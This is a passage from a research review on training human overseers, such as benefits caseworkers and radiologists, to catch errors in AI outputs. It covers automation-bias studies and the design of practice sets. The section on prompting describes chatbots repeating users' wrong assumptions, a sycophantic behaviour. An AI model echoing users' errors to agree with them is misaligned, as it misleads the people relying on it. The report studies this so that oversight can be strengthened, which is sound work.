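| c, from the average rates | 0.51 | 0.15 |

False alarms and catches both rose, but only the rise in false alarms was statistically significant. The lower criterion suggests that the text made pupils more suspicious. The fall in d′ may well be due to chance in such a small group, but there is no sign of an improvement.

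Puppart and Aru doubt that general distrust explains the result, because distrust should also have reduced acceptance of wrong solutions. But acceptance of wrong solutions did fall by seven points, and with 17 pupils in one group and 19 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

Pupils who rejected a wrong solution usually chose another wrong answer. Across both groups, pupils accepted 52% of the wrong solutions, replaced 33% with another wrong answer and replaced only 15% with the right one, although the puzzles came from a competition for 13- and 14-year-olds. Pupils who rejected a correct solution always ended up with a wrong answer, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining choices.

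Short texts sometimes help. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which about five minutes of reading reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The French pupils did better than the Estonian ones, possibly because they practised for part of their two hours while the Estonian pupils only read, but the tasks and ages also differed.

### Asking in a way that doesn't invite agreement

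Lessons can also change what the model writes, since its answer depends partly on what the user types. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to teach people to get less agreement and more criticism from a chatbot. Their 60 participants, aged 50 on average, had little experience with chatbots. In two survival scenarios before the training and two after, each participant ranked objects by usefulness, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version.

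Everyone watched a video that mentioned models' tendency to agree. One group then saw general tips on writing prompts, while the other learned to leave personal assumptions out of a prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence. The comparison therefore shows what the specific strategies added to a general warning.

Neither the training nor the passage of time made a significant difference to the final rankings, and the model was about as likely as before to repeat participants' wrong choices somewhere in its advice. It did become less likely to put a wrong object at exactly the rank the participant had given it, with odds about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. Some of this drop may be a return to normal, because the group that learned the strategies had started with closer agreement between its rankings and the model's on a related measure.

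Part of the problem may be that people can't discuss their thinking with a model without revealing some of it. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that words already in a conversation become more likely to appear again, even if the model has no tendency to please the user. A caseworker can ask how many hours the rule requires instead of asking "he works enough hours, doesn't he?" But if she has typed the wrong number of hours, neutral wording won't correct it. Better prompts may improve the reply, but she still has to check it.

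### Acting as the model, or training one

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had American adults play the part of a language model in training. They chose likely next words, imitated sample answers and picked the responses that a reward system rated higher, while a score showed how well they were doing. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Among the 274 people in the analysis, those who did the role-play rated their own AI literacy at 55 out of 70, compared with 51 for those who watched the video.

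Their behaviour also changed. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a cause, or promoted a particular hotel. The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower after the role-play, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Fan and colleagues measured resistance to persuasion and did not test whether anyone could spot a false statement. Resisting wasn't always the better choice in this experiment, since there is nothing wrong with giving to a charity. In all three situations, people who had done the role-play were less likely to be persuaded, which could mean that they had just become warier. Among people who paid anything, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61).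 That hints that they were distinguishing somewhat between the requests, but the subgroups were small.

In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) let students train a real but tiny model in a web browser. The model produced random characters at first and more coherent text within minutes. Before and after doing this as homework, 162 students in a Finnish introductory computing course explained why models sometimes write nonsense. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of what the researchers counted as misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly, fell from 37 to 10.

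This shows only a change in what the students knew. Pope and Tedre did not observe how the students used a chatbot, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without doing the homework. Some of what the students learned could mislead them, since a bad web search can cause errors in a chatbot that searches the web. An overseer who knows that a model depends on its training data still may not know which document to open.

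Other studies have relied on what people say they do or intend to do. *Demystify, Use, Reflect* (2025) surveyed 244 students in a revised computing course, and fewer of them said afterwards that they did nothing to verify a model's answers. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images on Australian adults without university education. Both reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems and did not change their intention to ask about less risky ones. This selectivity is encouraging, but stated intentions may not last once someone is worried about their health.

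Good intentions can also fade as people get used to a chatbot. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes a course in which students became less critical even though they knew about the models' limits. The review calls this "verification drift" and attributes it to the models' human-like manner, authoritative tone and detailed answers. All the behavioural tests described so far took place within two days of the training, too soon to show much drift.

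### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Two hours may be too little. The 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial that Sánchez describes had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports what happened when they then received bad advice.

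Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases, with ChatGPT's recommendations available alongside the usual reference works. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

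Three other physicians, who didn't know which group anyone was in, marked the answers. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence on both sides and sensible next steps. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). That difference is averaged over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the cases that contained them by an average of about 28 points.

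Twenty hours of general AI education did not make physicians immune to specific errors in their own field, and they still lost 28 points on each flawed case. The trial can't show whether the training reduced that loss, because the plan registered beforehand, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), included no untrained group. It also included no group working without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

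The result is still discouraging for non-experts. The physicians knew enough medicine to recognize the errors and had other sources to consult. An overseer without that knowledge would depend much more on remembering to check and knowing where to look.

### Explaining the cause or practising the check

The evidence that people know more than they act on is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because only Li and colleagues both tested people's knowledge and recorded how the same people behaved. Clerc and colleagues used questionnaires instead of a knowledge test, and found no relation between what pupils said about ChatGPT and how well they solved the science problems with it (r = 0.01). A supervisor who judged a course by asking caseworkers how well they now understood AI would probably learn little about how they would handle a wrong reply.

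People may not need the explanation at all, since some students looked up current events without knowing about the cutoff. The caseworker can look for paragraph 412.7 in the manual without knowing how a model chooses its words. People's checking changed most clearly when the right action was easy and they had either practised something similar or just seen what happened without it. Reading about how ChatGPT fails, without any practice, mainly made pupils reject correct solutions more often.

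None of these studies compared a course that taught only the checks with one that also explained the causes. Learning the causes might convince people that checking is worth the trouble, or help them with an error that the course didn't cover. Until someone makes that comparison, an office with two hours for training would probably do best to explain briefly how models work and have its caseworkers spend most of the time looking up paragraphs, confirming limits and redoing sums.

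## Error-detection training in radiology

Radiologists practise on real cases for years before they work alone, so their field is a natural place to look for evidence about learning to catch errors. It also has an answer key, which the food-assistance office lacks. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) was cancer, and several years without cancer suggest that it wasn't. For decades, researchers have studied how radiologists make mistakes, and many radiologists now check the output of AI systems. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

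The comparison with the caseworker has limits. Radiologists are experts who could usually read the image without the AI, whereas she could not reliably work out the student's benefits. An AI system for mammograms typically gives a score or marks a spot, so its errors don't divide into fabrication, outdated knowledge, misattribution and reasoning slips. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* points out that radiologists overlook or misjudge findings but rarely report ones that don't exist, whereas AI models sometimes do. Training designed around what people overlook may therefore be poor preparation for spotting invented paragraphs. Radiology is more useful for studying whether knowledge and experience protect people when a system they trust gives a wrong answer.

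### How radiologists miss things

Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, put the error rate of practising radiologists at 3% to 6% and sort the errors into three groups. System errors come from faulty equipment or poor images. In visual-perception errors, the radiologist doesn't notice an abnormality or mistakes it for normal tissue, perhaps because of tiredness, haste or an interruption. In cognitive errors, the largest group, the radiologist sees the abnormality but misinterprets it. These make up as much as 74% of errors with some types of imaging. The office's nearest equivalent to a system error is an out-of-date manual, which training caseworkers would not fix.

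Eye-tracking researchers classify missed findings differently. In a search failure, the radiologist's eyes never land near the abnormality. In a recognition failure, the eyes pass over the abnormality too briefly for the radiologist to register it. In a decision failure, the radiologist looks at the spot for some time and then dismisses it.

The caseworker could miss the error about the student's working hours in the same three ways. She might skip the sentence about his jobs, read it without adding up the hours, or add them up and decide that 19 is close enough to 20. A fixed order of checks would help with the first failure because it takes her to every part of the reply. For the second, she needs many examples with quick feedback, including correct replies that look like wrong ones, so that she learns what to notice. For the third, she needs borderline cases with known answers, which would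 show her where to draw the line. These recommendations follow from the definitions of the failures, not from a trial.

General lessons about biased thinking look less promising. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do, and training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

Radiologists also tend to stop looking once they have found something, a habit known as "satisfaction of search". In the food-assistance example, the caseworker might correct the reference to paragraph 412.7, which doesn't exist, feel that she had done her job, and miss the arithmetic error, which is the only one that changes the outcome. Practice replies should therefore sometimes contain more than one error. Experience may weaken the habit. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) collected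 comments from radiologists who read brain scans. One comment was that very experienced colleagues look more carefully for a second aneurysm after finding the first, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when an AI system gives them a wrong answer. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories in which 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 are suspicious. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

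| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, yet its members got only five or six of the 12 right. The inexperienced radiologists got two or three.

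The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong. An office that tested its caseworkers mostly on correct replies could therefore fail to tell good overseers from poor ones.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right without one. Some of those mammograms may have been harder than the rest. The drop is so large that the wrong suggestions probably explain much of it, but the exact share is unknown.

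AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later experiment with subtler errors. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category, which made the errors plausible. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When they read the mammogram first, they abandoned a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 34%, so forming an opinion first gave them little protection. With the recommendation first, the rate was 42% for the least experienced radiologists and 30% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people.

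### Students and residents

Students are closer to non-expert overseers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays of hands, arms and elbows to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take the images, and some also interpret them. Each participant judged three examinations, first without help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

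Before they saw any AI output, the students could barely tell abnormal examinations from normal ones. They reported an abnormality on 63% of the images from abnormal examinations and on 60% of those from normal ones.

| | AI right: accuracy before | After | AI wrong: accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

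Students gained about as much as radiographers when the AI was right, but lost more than twice as much when it was wrong. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds 33% of the time, against 19% for radiographers. Before seeing the AI's output, both groups did better on the examinations it got wrong than on those it got right. They were therefore well placed to correct the AI where it was weak, but many students moved towards its answer instead.

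These figures are rough. The "before" scores cover single images and the "after" scores cover whole examinations, so some of the gains may come from seeing more views. More than 40% of participants used a phone. The differences in accuracy between students and radiographers were not statistically significant. The heatmaps alone made people less accurate on abnormal examinations, perhaps by highlighting the wrong places.

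The experiment most like the caseworker's job used text instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) 15 invented breast cases. Each case described the patient's history and scan findings, followed by an AI estimate of cancer risk. The estimate was correct in one version of each case and clearly wrong in the other, and each resident saw only one version. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were further along and had completed a period of work in breast imaging.

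The early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77% of cases when the estimates were correct and 45% when they were wrong. The advanced residents' rate hardly changed, from 91% to 89%. After adjustment for case type, the advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of the early-stage residents'.

Both groups had some sense of when the AI's estimates were wrong. The advanced residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones, and the early-stage residents' fell from 4 to 3. The early-stage residents' doubts were apparently too weak to change many of their decisions.

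This experiment also gives some evidence on whether people need to name a problem correctly to act correctly. When the AI's estimate was right, early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 92% of malignant cases but chose the right BI-RADS group in only 44%. When the estimate was wrong, their recommendations were right only 48% of the time, so they may have been following the AI rather than overseeing it.

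The advanced residents' success suggests that training in the subject protects people from bad advice, which is the most encouraging result in the radiology studies for anyone planning a course. But the researchers did not randomly assign residents to the breast-imaging work, and the advanced group also had more years of general training. The researchers and ChatGPT wrote the cases, so the descriptions may have been clearer than real reports.

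Residents can also benefit from AI when nobody has planted errors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated mammograms, then reconsidered their ratings four weeks later with a commercial AI system's output. They changed the category in 9.7% of readings. After seeing the AI's output, they identified 82.3% of the breasts that two experts had rated suspicious by consensus, up from 72.0%, and their agreement with the experts on the other breasts stayed about the same. Nobody reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain part of the improvement.

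### False positives and false negatives

An AI system that looks for disease can report disease that isn't there (a false positive) or miss disease that is (a false negative). The evidence is mixed on which error misleads people more.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, analysed the decisions of five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The first reading was without AI. For the others, the researchers supplied results from a fictitious AI, including eight false positives and four false negatives. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms twice, the second time with a real AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers chose the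 mammograms to include 14 false positives and 14 false negatives.

The table shows how often readers were right without the wrong advice and then with it. For the residents, the first figure is their accuracy when the AI's estimate was correct. For the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study, the second figure is from the reading in which they believed the AI's results would be recorded and saw no box around the suspicious area.

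| Readers | AI missed the disease | AI reported disease that wasn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | 97% → 67% | 49% → 14% |
| Experienced readers, mammograms (Taib and colleagues) | 71% → 39% | 21% → 39% |
| Early-stage residents, written cases (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 92% → 48% | 76% → 48% |
| Advanced residents, written cases (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 88% → 96% | 92% → 92% |

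False negatives greatly harmed performance in three of the four rows. False positives harmed the performance of the chest radiologists and early-stage residents, but the experienced mammogram readers did better with false positives than with no AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of esophageal examinations, found that both kinds of error led examiners to wrongly change their decisions.

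The way the AI presented its advice may explain the improvement in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Their AI gave each marked spot a score from 0 to 100, while the fictitious AI in the chest study gave only "abnormal" or "normal". AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three spots, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers were only 21% accurate on these images without AI, so the images were hard for people too, which also left plenty of room for improvement on a second reading.

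The results for missed disease are more consistent. In an older study that Bernstein and colleagues cite, readers without computer assistance recognized 46% of the cancers that a detection program had missed, compared with 21% for readers who used the program. One explanation is that a mark gives the reader something to inspect and reject. When the AI misses an abnormality, the reader has to find it even though the absence of a mark suggests that nothing is there.

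Eye-tracking partly supports this explanation. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that readers with AI looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Overall accuracy rose, but a cancer outside the marked areas would be easier to miss. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. This difference is small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity, so reduced searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and accepted the AI's assessment.

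Disease is also much rarer in real screening than in these experiments, and readers miss a larger share of cases when it is rarer, as the Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

### When pathologists missed cancers with the AI

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) shows both directions of error in the same system. Eight pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, classified 115 slides from throat biopsies, once with an AI system and once without. The AI helped overall, raising the share of invasive cancers they identified from 83% to 89%.

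The AI wrongly diagnosed cancer on three slides, and the pathologists corrected all three, although the AI's confidence was high on two of them. They were less successful when the AI missed a cancer. In 19 readings on six slides, both the AI and the pathologist missed the cancer. In five of those readings, the pathologist appears to have found it when working without the AI. Those five are the clearest evidence of harm, because the pathologists might have missed the others anyway.

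The AI had reported low confidence on all six slides, which should have warned the pathologists. The less experienced ones followed it anyway and accepted diagnoses of normal tissue or mild changes. Specialists in head and neck disease also missed cancers, but they chose "high-grade dysplasia", a serious precancerous diagnosis, which is a less dangerous mistake. A simple count of catches and misses doesn't show when an overseer is partly right.

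The pathologists disagreed with the AI on about a third of the slides, but they corrected a mistake in only around 30% of those cases. In many of the others, the AI was right. These mostly concerned the difference between normal tissue and mild changes, where an error does little harm. How often people override a system is therefore a poor measure of how well they oversee it.

### Which errors experience protects against

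Experience seems to protect people better against false positives than against false negatives. Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of confident "not present" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern when the suggested category was too high. Inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on their measure of bias, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

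By contrast, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them. The advanced residents seem to be an exception because they resisted estimates that were much too low. But their cases described the abnormality in words, so they had to judge what it meant without having to find it. Knowledge may help readers most when they have already been shown the evidence.

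The chest X-ray results show that experience doesn't always protect against false positives. Some people may also follow a false positive without believing it. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences.

The caseworker can inspect fabricated paragraphs, outdated limits, misattributed claims and faulty sums because they appear in the chatbot's reply, just as a radiologist can inspect a marked spot. An omission, such as a deduction the chatbot left out, is more like an unmarked cancer, because nothing in the reply prompts her to look for it.

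### Teaching readers how the AI fails

No openly available trial seems to have taught readers an AI system's typical errors and then measured whether they caught more of them. Several researchers recommend such training, but their proposals are not evidence that it works. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team proposes structured lessons on common AI failures and teaching based on cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Dratsch suggests teaching users how the system reasons. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) advises people who perform ultrasound scans to check that an automatic measurement starts and ends at the right points and gives a plausible value. That advice is specific enough to practise, and it resembles checking an income limit against the current table.

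The preparation in some of the experiments may have made readers less likely to catch AI errors. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed readers five correct AI findings to build their trust in the software. These choices made sense for studying automation bias. An office that introduced its chatbot with a few impressive answers would be preparing its caseworkers in much the same way.

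Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues gave pathologists a video tutorial and a written guide, and displayed the AI's confidence beside each diagnosis. They concluded that this was not enough for less experienced pathologists, who ignored low confidence scores. However, every pathologist received the same instruction, so the study can't show whether it helped. The researchers say they didn't test further training because they had few slides on which the AI had misled people, and pathologists who saw those slides again might have remembered the answers without learning to recognize the error.

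The protection that subject knowledge gives may also fade. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Before AI became routine, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without it; afterward, they found them in 22.4%. One such study can't rule out other causes, but it is a reason to have overseers keep working through some cases without AI.

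## Choosing practice cases and giving feedback

Psychologists have let trainees experience an automated aid's failures in simulated control rooms, then recorded how the trainees coped with new ones. These experiments are close to a trial of lessons on an AI system's typical errors, which radiology seems to lack. Along with research on visual search and category learning, they offer some guidance for writing practice cases for caseworkers. None of this research used chatbot replies, so applying it to a benefits question takes some inference.

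### Which errors to include

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 engineering students look after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. It could fail by giving no alarm or by identifying the wrong fault. The students had already learned to find and manage faults by hand, so unlike the caseworker, they could have done the job without the aid.

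The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For about half of them, it missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the later test, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
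| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |

Practice with missed faults protected the students against missed faults but not against wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with about equal numbers from each group. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarize, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more attentive while the aid was silent.

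Another experiment tested 45 people a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. No experiment found that training on one kind of failure protected people against the other, but all these groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

The students who had only heard a warning caught up after the first missed fault. They apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, where a miss did no harm. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. The students' results are compatible with that conclusion, since practice greatly reduced one kind of error but didn't eliminate it.

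The caseworker's equivalent of a silent aid is a chatbot that leaves out a deduction, and her equivalent of a wrong diagnosis is a chatbot that gives the wrong income limit. Practice on false statements would probably not make her look for omissions, so she needs a separate exercise for omissions. Each of the four kinds of error probably needs its own cases too. Fabrications are the easiest to write, but a practice set full of them might teach her only to look up paragraph numbers.

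The practice cases for each kind of error should also vary. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers practised spotting knives in X-rayed luggage. They improved, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of other sizes. If every outdated reply in the practice set concerns an income limit, a trainee may learn to check only income limits. The office's record of the chatbot's mistakes is the best source of varied and realistic cases.

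### How many correct replies to mix in

Trainees need to practice on correct replies too, to learn what not to flag. A set that is half right and half wrong gives them equal practice at catching errors and avoiding false alarms. But errors are much rarer in real oversight work, and this changes how people judge replies.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts visual search research by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

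*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because less precise studies tended to report more extreme effects. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

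How often people spot a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one chatbot reply in 50 is wrong and the four kinds of error are equally common, a caseworker will see each kind in about one reply in 200.

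### Whether to group or alternate the kinds

A trainee could see errors grouped by kind, such as five fabrications and then five outdated figures, or with the kinds alternating. According to *What you learn is more than what you see*, a review of how the order of examples affects learning, most research favours alternating. In one experiment it cites, by Kornell and Bjork, people learned the styles of 12 artists better when they saw paintings that alternated between artists than when the paintings were grouped by artist.

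The usual explanation is that people notice differences between things they see one after another. Grouping helps them notice what the members of a category share. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning Depends on One's Learning Strategy* (2025) points out that grouping can work better when a rule defines the category and its members otherwise look different.

Alternation should therefore help with kinds of error that people confuse, such as fabrication and misattribution, but only if the trainee can see the difference. A reply that cites paragraph 412.7, which doesn't exist, looks just like one that cites paragraph 305, which exists but is about something else. Showing her the two replies in turn would teach her little unless she also looked up both paragraphs in the manual.

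Reasoning slips may be an exception to alternating kinds of error. One might be a wrong sum, another a weekly wage compared with a monthly limit, and a third an exemption that the chatbot mentioned and then ignored. Seeing two or three in a row could help a trainee notice that in each case the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow. After that, alternating also makes her choose the check herself, which she doesn't have to do in a block of fabrications because she already knows which check to use.

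All this is a prediction from experiments on paintings and similar material. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders for errors in a model's replies.

### When to reveal the answer

Trainees should commit to a judgment before they see the answer, and they should see the answer while they still remember their reasons. In the high-school lesson, some students said that learning about their earlier mistakes had made them switch to a search engine.

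Feedback can show trainees what they should have spotted, as well as whether they were right. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) kept each practice image on the screen for three seconds after the person answered, with a red circle around the target. The equivalent for a chatbot reply would be to highlight the wrong words and show the relevant paragraph of the manual next to them.

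Feedback also gives people a common standard. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked people whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. People drew the line in much the same place when they got feedback, but in different places when they didn't. Trainees need feedback for the same reason when they have to label a false quotation or a half-real reference.

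Feedback after every answer has a drawback when errors are rare. Partway through their experiment, Lyu and colleagues cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without telling participants. People who received feedback after each answer then became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue, while people without feedback generally became more willing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback learned that most of their mistakes were now false alarms, so they answered "blue" less readily, and that people without feedback noticed only that they were rarely answering "blue" and compensated by answering it more readily.

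The same thing happens in a task closer to the caseworker's. Weatherford and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment in which untrained people compared a face with an identity card and accepted or rejected the card. They accepted a larger share of the fakes when only 10% of the cards were fake, and feedback made this worse. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in criterion when people received feedback on every answer.

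Immediate feedback therefore makes sense while the practice set contains many errors. In a run with a realistic share of errors, a trainee who got feedback after every reply would mostly learn that she could have accepted the reply, so the trainer can hold the results back until the end.

### How to raise the difficulty

There is little direct evidence on whether practice should start with blatant or subtle errors, but untrained people in Nahar and colleagues' first experiment caught blatant falsehoods about twice as often as subtle ones. Trainees who are still learning what each check involves should probably start with blatant errors. If they miss one, it is more likely because they misunderstood the check than because the error was hard to spot.

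The trainer can then make the error smaller, for example by changing an income limit by $40 instead of $400. Next, the trainer can lengthen the reply so that the error is surrounded by many true sentences. Later replies can contain two errors, so that trainees don't stop after finding one. It also helps to include correct replies that look suspicious, such as one that cites a real paragraph with an unusually high number.

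A case is too hard if the trainee can't settle it with the documents she has. Such a case may still be useful if the right response is to refer it to a supervisor, but then the answer key has to list referral as the correct answer.

### A set of 40 replies

Suppose the office has time for 40 practice replies. Twenty are correct, and the other twenty contain five errors of each kind. Each wrong reply has a matching correct reply that differs only in the error. The examples below use the invented manual from earlier and give the relevant sentence from each reply.

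| Kind of error | Correct twin | Wrong twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A student must work at least 20 hours a week (paragraph 408.2). | A student must work at least 20 hours a week (paragraph 412.7). |
| Misattribution | A student must work at least 20 hours a week (paragraph 408.2). | A student must work at least 20 hours a week (paragraph 305). |
| Outdated knowledge | The income limit is $1,620 a month. | The income limit is $1,580 a month. |
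| Reasoning slip | He works 12 hours and 7 hours, so he does not meet the 20-hour rule. | He works 12 hours and 7 hours, so he meets the 20-hour rule. |

Each wrong reply has a correct twin of the same length, topic and tone, so trainees can't use those features to spot errors. Without twins, if the wrong replies happened to be longer or were mostly about students, a trainee could score well by distrusting long replies or students. The direction of the errors has to vary too. If every reasoning slip led to a wrong approval, trainees might just learn to doubt approvals.

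The set can run in three stages.

| Replies | Pairs of each kind | How the trainee sees them | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1 | Twins side by side, with the manual page | Blatant |
| 9–24 | 2 | One at a time, kinds alternating | Blatant, then smaller |
| 25–40 | 2 | One at a time, in random order | Subtle |

In the first stage, the trainee finds the difference between the twins and uses the manual to decide which is wrong. From reply 9 onwards, she accepts or flags each reply, chooses a check, carries it out, and only then names the kind of error. She sees the answer immediately afterwards. In these later stages, the trainer should keep twins well apart and change the client's name, because a trainee who recognizes a reply can work out the answer from its twin.

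Counting the pairs a trainee gets right gives her a useful score. A pair counts only if she flags the version with the error and accepts the correct one. If she flags everything, she catches all 20 errors but gets no pairs right. She also gets none right if she accepts everything. Tossing a coin for each version would get her about five of the 20 pairs.

Five of each kind is a starting point. If an office already knows that its caseworkers miss outdated limits far more often than invented paragraphs, it could add more pairs with outdated limits and drop some with invented paragraphs.

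### When only one reply in fifty is wrong

A hypothetical trainee finishes the set with a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, which gives a d′ of about 1.35 and a criterion of zero. She then starts work in an office where one reply in fifty is wrong, and at first she judges exactly as she did in training.

| | Practice set | 1,000 replies at work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 20 | 20 |
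| Wrong replies she flags | 15 | 15 |
| Correct replies | 20 | 980 |
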